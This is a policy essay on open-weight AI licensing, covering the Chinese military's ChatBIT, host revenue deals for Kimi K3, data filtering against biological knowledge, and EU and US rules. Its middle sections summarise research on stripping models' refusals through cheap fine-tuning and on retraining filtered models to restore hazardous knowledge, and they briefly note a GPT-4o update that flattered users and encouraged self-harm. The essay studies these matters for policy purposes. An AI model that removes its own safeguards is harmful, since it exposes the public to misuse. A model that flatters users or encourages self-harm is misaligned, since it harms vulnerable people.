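The best-known breach of a behavioural restriction involved the Chinese military. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers built a military assistant called ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. In the researchers' own tests, ChatBIT had about 90% of the ability of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They did not specify in the paper what the army would use it for.

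Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". There is no public sign that Meta sued the researchers or took other action against them, and it probably could have done little, since they already had the weights. Stallman's argument that a state will ignore a licence and protect itself in its own courts fits this case well.

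The researchers published under their own names and institutions, which is how journalists found them. Being identifiable did not matter because they had no business with Meta to lose. The licence let Meta say publicly that it had not approved the work, which may have helped the company as it faced questions in Washington. It did not stop the work or make it more expensive.

Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports that Meta then revised its policy on military use to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Before the change, an American contractor that followed the licence would have avoided the model while researchers for the Chinese military built on it. A ban that only law-abiding organisations respect can therefore give an advantage to those that ignore it. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, still described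 enforcing the military ban as a challenge the following year.

### Cursor, Rakuten and the missing credit

Companies have also built products on open-weight models without telling their customers. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users. According to Yuskeselieva, Cursor advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An independent developer noticed this within hours from the data that Cursor's servers returned. Cursor's co-founder said it had been a mistake not to name the base model.

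K2.5's modified MIT licence required very successful products built on the model to display the model's name. It is unclear whether Cursor broke this term. Cursor used the model through a host, Fireworks AI, and Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", which suggests that any permission Cursor needed came from a private agreement. Moonshot did not complain publicly, and it gained good publicity when Fortune (2026) later cited Composer 2 as evidence that Moonshot's models were making inroads in Silicon Valley.

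Cursor's users learned which model wrote their code from a stranger who had looked at the server's responses, not from the licence. Yuskeselieva argues that licences will often fail to inform users in this way, because someone who uses a model through a host never downloads it and so never sees the licence file. The host knows which model it runs but does not normally send the licence with each answer.

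Moonshot has since allowed exceptions to its attribution requirement. In July 2026 the American host Together AI (2026) announced that customers who fine-tune Kimi models on its platform may remove the attribution the licence otherwise requires.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, also built a model on DeepSeek V3 in March 2026. DeepSeek released the first V3 weights under its own licence, which lists banned uses, and a later version under MIT. If Rakuten used the later version, it only had to include the copyright notice and the licence text. The audits found these missing almost everywhere, so the same omission by Rakuten would attract attention mainly because the company is famous.

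### Why cloud companies make deals with Moonshot

Hosts have behaved very differently from ChatBIT's makers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under a licence that sets a $20 million revenue threshold for hosts. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

On the day K3 was released, Willison counted seven hosts selling it on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. Together AI announced its partnership two days later. A day after that, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud customers could use the model through Fireworks.

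The largest companies took longer. In late August, The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. On 21 September, 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026; roughly, "Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas cloud companies takes effect") reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for running models, and would share revenue with Moonshot. Alibaba's cloud business had made a similar deal. The report does not give Amazon's percentage.

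Amazon reportedly made a deal, even though it might have had a respectable argument that nobody owns copyright in weights and that it had never agreed to the licence. Hosts have several reasons to do this. A host has to advertise the models it sells, so Moonshot would notice immediately if one did not pay. It has money that a court could award to Moonshot, and its corporate customers may not want to depend on a disputed service. A host also wants access to future models and help running them. Together AI's partnership gives it every future open-weight Kimi model on the day of release, and Moonshot checks that K3 runs properly on its machines. A host that fought the licence could keep the K3 weights but might have to do without this help.

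Someone who downloads K3 under a false name has none of these reasons to comply. Moonshot does not know they exist, and they need nothing more from the company once they have the files. There are few such people for K3, because few can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines. Most users have to go through a host, so terms that bind hosts affect a much larger share of them than they would for a model that fits on a laptop.

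The agreements also give governments a new way to intervene. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks American courts might treat a plain download of weights as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, which the Commerce Department could try to block on national security grounds. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host could not lawfully keep paying it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model and acquiring chips illegally. Moonshot has denied that K3 owes its performance to copying. Under the plain MIT licence, hosts would not need a contract that officials could block.

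### What developers ask of hosts

A developer with this much influence over hosts could require safeguards, such as filtering requests for help with nerve agents, closing the accounts of customers who keep asking, or reporting serious cases.

The publicly known terms are almost entirely commercial. The unresolved issues in Moonshot's talks with the American companies included how to divide revenue, who gets access to data, and how to audit customers' token use. Together AI's announcement covers launch dates, performance, fine-tuning and attribution, but not misuse. The contracts are private and could contain safety terms, but a host that sells to cautious businesses would have good reason to advertise such terms.

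The token audits suggest that safety terms would be feasible, since a host that accepts outside checks on how much text its customers process could probably also accept checks on whether its filters work. But customers might object more strongly. Together AI promises "zero data retention", which appeals to a bank that does not want copies of its documents on someone else's servers. A host that keeps no requests can still block a dangerous one as it arrives, but it would have trouble investigating afterwards or spotting a customer who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions.

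OpenRAIL-M and the older Gemma terms require hosts to impose certain clauses on their customers. These clauses are a much weaker safeguard than a filter, and there is little evidence that hosts enforce them. Moonshot seems to have shown that a developer can get large hosts to accept costly terms, but it has used this power to obtain payment.

### When someone complains to a repository

Repositories such as Hugging Face could check licences when people upload models, but they mostly leave this to the uploader. Jewitt and colleagues write that Hugging Face's policy asks for a licence file but that the site does not enforce it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, they propose that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licences of a project's components next to its own and warn when they conflict. They found no tool that can follow a licence from one site to the other. They also advise rights holders who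 need compliance to use contracts or *gated access*, which requires people to accept terms or ask permission before downloading.

Takedowns usually begin with a complaint, and the well-known ones concern copyright. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled as MIT-licensed, which the books' owners had never approved. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights holders, forced its withdrawal. By then developers had used it to train models, including versions of Llama and Claude, and deleting the dataset did not change them.

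The alliance had a strong case because books are clearly protected by copyright. Meta relied on a much weaker claim in the notices it sent about the first Llama model that same year, and then abandoned them. There seems to be no well-documented case of a repository removing a model because its publisher had dropped the original bans on harmful uses, even though the audits suggest that many publishers do this. Removal would stop only new downloads from that page.

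## What a holder of the weights can do whatever the licence says

When a repository takes down a model, everyone who has downloaded it still has a working copy. They can run it on a machine the developer cannot see, train it further, and hand it to a friend on a disk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) identifies these abilities as the main reason the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage.

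### Why developers cannot recall a release

A developer that hosts its own model can reverse a bad update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the faulty one could keep using it.

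A developer's power to withdraw a model can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A product built on downloaded weights would have kept working.

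People who hold the weights have most of this security even if the developer can revoke their licence, which a libre licence would not allow. Google's older Gemma terms, for example, rely on users who break them to delete their own copies.

An old release can also limit the benefit of a safer new one. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to hack (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. But Moonshot had published the original K3's weights in July, and anyone who wants a model for hacking can still use those. The change therefore reduces risk only to the extent that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at hacking than K3.

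Developers cannot recall released weights, so it makes sense to look for problems before release. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing after finding that the model had become better at exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases, in which a developer offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. A staged release can reveal misuse that the developer's testers had not thought of, but people planning serious misuse may wait until they can download the weights.

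### How much effort it takes to remove refusals

Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites early experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model, with less than $200 of computing. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals by accident.

Researchers have since tried to train safeguards that resist tampering. They usually measure resistance in fine-tuning *steps*, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues) still put the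 computation needed to undo safeguards added after the main training at close to zero.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated people are the greater concern. But Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and a person who downloads one of these needs no more skill than any other user. One well-documented harm is that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

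The largest models may be harder to modify cleanly. A July 2026 commentary from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center describes removing refusals from models that large as uncertain, and reports that it often makes them worse at other things. That gives some protection, but it probably won't last, since people get better at modifying a model the longer they have it.

Some models may have few effective safeguards to remove. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests, according to TechInformed. Meta, by contrast, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without outside filters. A Meta-supported toolkit added support for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Legitimate developers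 need such tools, but the tools also make further training easier for everyone else. The safety training probably does most to restrain people who use the model as Meta supplied it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads is misdirected, because hosted models that offer fine-tuning have the same weakness. It cites an experiment that compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair objection to the view that hosting alone solves the problem. But a host can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the customised model, shut it down, or stop offering fine-tuning altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* claims that removing safeguards is "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. It is right about irreversibility, but removing them can hardly be far cheaper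 than it was in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning the material at all, so someone who wants the missing ability has to train the model on it, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this defence on knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

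1. A keyword search checked every document against a list of terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. This cleared about 92% of the main collection very cheaply.
2. A small AI model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material. The filter removed those above a set score and kept the others, so that a news story that mentioned two viruses would not necessarily disappear.

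The second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the language model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main collection.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

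The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The filter's effect also lasted through ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a leading defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models twice through the same 24,453 papers. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training lasted.

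### The limits of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra computing costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack takes about ten hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, and costs roughly $50.

The right text to train on may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than harmless substitutes, because it requires people who can recognise it. However, an attacker would not need to write good tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the training text alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the first attacker publishes the dataset or the retrained model, others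 can copy it without paying that cost again.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They note that a person who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model. That is reassuring if finding the facts is the hard part, but less so if the person needs the model to explain the paper.

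Filtering training data seems to keep knowledge out of a model, but not unwanted behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and some are more vulnerable to certain attacks than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to help with a bad request needs no special information. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche topic, and one test found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, which draws on much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's changes to K3.1 Pro face this difficulty.

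The models in the experiment were also small and weak by the standards of 2025. They answered exam questions but did not plan or carry out laboratory work, so the results do not show how much real help a filtered frontier model would give.

### Results from 2026

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the same defence on *protein language models*, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models as open weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viruses out of the training data.

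The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was bigger in larger models. In the largest model, most of the decline in predicting viral sequences came from a single family, the retroviruses.

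Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took an estimated 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, at a cost of $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for developers of larger models. But an attacker would need to spend little on the dataset, the main expense in the text experiment, because the sequences came from a public database that biologists use every day.

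Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a text. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

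| Model size (millions of parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with size, and the method did little damage to the models' general knowledge, though it removed some of their knowledge of biology. If the trend continued up to frontier models, it would be a major improvement. But the absolute numbers are tiny. Two million tokens is about as much text as fifteen or twenty books, or 0.01% of the largest model's training data. The figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting the text of medical papers is a different test from answering exam questions. On medical questions,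 the suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered ones for longer, until the end of Glarou and Jaggi's attacks.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still ranks filtering among the most durable defences and recommends combining it with others. That seems right, provided "durable" means that an attacker needs more effort and better data. The 2026 experiments give little support to the framework's stronger claim that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned, since an attacker can teach the model that capability.

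### Why filtering works the same under every licence

A developer filters the training data before the weights exist. If it then released the weights under both the MIT licence and Meta's Llama terms, the two copies would be identical, so an attacker would need the same text and number of training steps to retrain either.

Filtering is also easier to reconcile with free-software principles than a ban on harmful uses. A model that knows no virology can be fully libre, as long as its users are allowed to teach it virology if they have the material. A developer who wants some protection against misuse can therefore use filtering and still release the model under a permissive licence.

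The licence can affect what happens after someone has retrained the model. MIT lets that person publish the result openly, but a licence that forbids removing safety measures does not, and it gives a repository a clearer reason to take the model down. Such a ban might make the retrained model harder to find, though repositories seem to remove few models for breaching one.

Rules about training data could make more difference than the licence on the weights. The Open Source AI Definition does not cover documents that a filter removed, but the method in *DETER* trains on some of them, even though the aim is to make the model worse. Read literally, the definition would then seem to require the developer to share the most dangerous documents if they are freely shareable, or at least to list where others can get them. That would give an attacker much of the text needed to undo the defence.

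### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. It is larger because it also includes scaling numbers shared by groups of weights and a part of the model that processes images.

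K3's weights are easy to store, since they fit on a two-terabyte drive. Running the model at a useful speed is much harder, because all the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the calculation, but the selection may change for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory.

The weights of Moonshot AI's K3 alone would fill 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model's structure has to divide evenly between the chips, which raises the number to 32. Hyperstack, which rents out such machines, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, a reduced rate for spare capacity that it can take back at any time. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. K3's deployment guide lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s, and AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its MI355Xs.

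At the same number of bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 3.9 gigabytes and could run on an ordinary laptop.

| | Kimi K3 | A 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| Size of the download | 1,561 gigabytes | About 3.9 gigabytes |
| Hardware | 32 H100s, or eight newer chips | A laptop |
| Cost of running it | $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a full year | Electricity |

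Both models are gratis, but most people who might download them can afford to run only the laptop model. If Moonshot charged $1,000 for K3's weights, that would equal less than 16 hours of hardware rental. The same charge would be nearly the whole cost of using the laptop model, so charging for weights would deter far more users of small models, which are probably the least dangerous.

Most people can pay a host instead of getting the hardware themselves. Willison found that most of the first hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, $64 buys over 4 million output tokens, so renting 32 chips makes financial sense only for someone who uses K3 very heavily. Renting may also appeal to someone who doesn't want a host to read their requests. That person must still open an account with the cloud company and provide a means of payment, but the company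 does not normally look at what customers run on rented machines.

Hardware costs therefore keep out casual users better than organised groups. An afternoon on 32 H100s costs a few hundred dollars, which a small criminal gang could afford. Fine-tuning K3 costs more than running it because it takes more memory, but a gang could use a version that someone else had modified. The protection also weakens with time, because a person who cannot afford to run K3 in 2026 can keep the file until better chips make it cheaper, even if Moonshot has changed its mind about the release by then.

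### Whether charging for weights would keep anyone out

Charging for libre weights would keep out no more people than charging for Stallman's Emacs tape did, because the licence lets one buyer give copies to everyone else. A hundred strangers could split a $10,000 price at $100 each. The developer would know who the first buyer was, but that buyer would have done nothing wrong by sharing the weights.

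A sale under a restrictive contract gives the developer more control. The developer can check buyers before they pay, refuse some of them and forbid the rest to pass the weights on. If a copy leaks, the developer has a list of suspects and a signed agreement to enforce against whoever leaked it. The price adds little to this control, because the developer could use the same checks and contract if the weights cost nothing, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model in 2023.

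Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The weights were free of charge, but researchers had to apply for them, and Meta decided case by case whom to approve under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread through BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file directly with one another. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices but did not get the copies back.

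The vetting process had to fail only once for the weights to leak. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking them, the chance that none of *n* recipients does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% for 100 recipients and less than 1% for 5,000. Real recipients are not independent, and some are much more careful than others, but the calculation suggests why vetting can work for a few trusted laboratories and will probably fail for a whole research community.

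LLaMA was fairly easy to leak because the applicants had paid nothing, the smaller files were quick to share, and few people thought the model dangerous. A company that had paid millions for exclusive use of a model would guard its copy better, if only to keep it from competitors. K3's size would slow a leak only slightly, since each of Hyperstack's four machines downloaded the whole file in about half an hour.

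According to Just Security, a law requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who receives a model would destroy the core of open access. The conflict is even greater for libre weights, because freedom 2, the freedom to redistribute copies, lets every approved recipient supply people the developer turned away, which makes vetting pointless.

Some researchers would vet people only for access to the dangerous part of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe training techniques that concentrate hazardous knowledge in a small subset of a model's weights, which the developer can remove before release. The public could download the reduced model under any licence, and approved researchers could use the complete one. If the developer sent those researchers the complete model, the weights could leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did. The developer could instead keep the complete model on its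 own servers and give each researcher a password, which it can cancel if the researcher shares it.

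## Laws that treat "free and open-source" models differently

A licence does little to limit what people can do with weights they already hold, but it can change the developer's regulatory duties. The European Union's AI Act excuses developers from some duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence", which EU officials read as requiring the model to be both libre and gratis. American proposals and China's draft export controls mostly depend instead on whether the public can get the weights.

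### The European exemption

The AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and puts most duties on the *provider*, normally the company that developed the model. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the exemption.

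| Duty of the provider | If the model qualifies as free and open-source |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request | Lifted |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems | Lifted |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
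| Publish a summary of the training content | Remains |

The exemption rests partly on the benefits of open models for research and the economy, and partly on transparency. A developer who publishes the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it has already told outsiders a good deal. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties on those subjects still apply.

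A model with *systemic risk* gets no exemption, whatever its licence. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must then meet all the duties above and several more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists as model evaluations, management of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also notify the Commission when developing the model. The exclusion makes sense given the reasons for the exemption, because publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but no worse at hacking, and published weights can't be recalled.

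A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. To test data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations each. That is below even the 10^23 at which the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose.

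The Act barely applies to people who modify a released model. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if they change it significantly, and the Commission's rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training computation. O'Brien and colleagues' main attack on their filtered models used about 300 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original training tokens. Someone who restores dangerous knowledge to a model this way, or fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests, therefore takes on none of a provider's duties.

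The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office can also order a provider to withdraw a model. For open weights, this would stop new downloads from the provider but leave existing copies in use. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

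The EU also amended the Act in 2026, through a law called the AI Omnibus. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"), reports that it postpones the rules on high-risk systems and bans systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The amendments appear not to have changed the open-source exemption.

### Libre and gratis in one test

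The Commission requires the licence to grant all four rights to access, use, modify and distribute the model. These rights look much like the four freedoms, but the right of access means that anyone interested must be able to get the model without paying. Someone who released libre weights only on a $150 tape, as Stallman once sold Emacs, would meet the Free Software Foundation's definition but fail the Commission's test.

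Under the guidelines, several restrictions disqualify a licence, including limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning people from sharing copies, setting thresholds based on the number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for specific uses. A licence may require people to credit the developer or to pass the model on under the same terms, so permissive and copyleft licences should both qualify.

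The Commission also checks for *monetisation*, which includes more than charging for the download. A developer fails this test if it gives academics free access but charges businesses, or charges for use above a certain scale. It also fails if the model is available only on the developer's own website and people must pay or watch advertisements there. Requiring personal data counts as monetisation unless the developer collects it strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it. A developer could therefore check downloaders' identities for safety reasons, but could not use the data to build a marketing list.

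A company may sell support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can use the open model without buying any of them. Very small businesses may also charge one another.

The test does not require developers to release training data, so bare weights under Apache 2.0 with suitable documentation can be "free and open-source" in European law, even though they fail the Open Source AI Definition. The Commission also describes free and open-source licensing as something that "makes use of copyright". If courts decide that copyright does not protect weights, no model would fit that description, though the Commission would be unlikely to want to abolish the exemption for that reason.

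The guidelines are least clear about safety restrictions. Paragraph 80 says that a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from rules on credit and redistribution. But paragraph 84 lets developers restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

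The sensible way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to treat safety restrictions as a narrow exception. A ban on designing biological weapons would probably qualify. A ban on all military work is harder to call proportionate, since it covers patient records at an army hospital as well as missiles. The guidelines are only the Commission's view, and the EU's courts could read the Act more strictly, so a developer who wants to be certain of the exemption would still choose MIT or Apache 2.0.

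### Four models under the European tests

DeepSeek's V4-Pro passes both tests easily. Its complete weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). DeepSeek charges for access to the model on its own servers, but people can use the weights without buying that service.

It is unclear whether V4-Pro counts as a systemic-risk model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but like Kimi K3 it uses only some of them for each token, so its total size is a poor guide to how much computation its training took. 荣 places the model among the world's ten best, which suggests that its training took close to 10^25 operations or more. If it took more, the MIT licence does not exempt DeepSeek from any obligations.

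Gemma 4 has the best claim to the exemption. Google releases it at no charge under Apache 2.0, and its largest version has about 30 billion parameters. A model of that size would reach the threshold only if it were trained on more than 50 trillion tokens, which is probably far more than Google used. Earlier Gemma models were doubtful cases, because Google banned more uses than safety required and reserved a right to restrict use remotely.

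Llama 4 does not qualify because very large companies need Meta's permission to use it, and the guidelines reject thresholds based on the number of users. Its exclusion of Europeans from the multimodal models also conflicts with the requirement that anyone can get the model. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, explains that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This may give Meta time to prepare, but it is unclear whether Meta put Llama 4 on that market when it withheld the licence from people who live there.

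Kimi K3 fails both tests. Large hosts need a separate agreement, which is a commercial licence for a specific use, and Moonshot asks them for a share of revenue, which looks like payment for use above a certain scale. A more generous licence probably would not have helped, because K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and its training would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers routinely train leading models on more than that.

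| Model | Libre test | Gratis test | Above the systemic-risk threshold? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Gemma 4 | Passes | Passes | Probably not | Probably |
| Llama 4 | Fails | Uncertain, since Meta may or may not charge for permission | Makes no difference to the exemption | No |
| Kimi K3 | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly | No |

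### American rules about availability

The main American study of open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, focused on availability from the start. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published it in July 2024 after President Biden ordered a review. The study looked at marginal risk, comparing these models with closed models and with other technology. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

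That approach gives a libre licence no special weight. If Meta's licence does not reduce what a criminal can do with Llama, the marginal risk is the same as it would be under the MIT licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences for exporting the weights of some very powerful models. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the rule exempted advanced open-source models because officials expected their economic and social benefits to outweigh the threats. Under this exemption, a company might have needed a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

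Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes renewed interest within the administration in banning leading Chinese models, with cybersecurity as the stated reason. By October the US had moved from proposals to sanctions, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that Beijing protested.

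Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to build the technical means to do so. Developers cannot switch off copies of open-weight models, so if the requirement covered those models, the only way to comply might be not to publish the weights.

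*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A power to block a model before release would suit open weights much better than a power to shut it down afterwards.

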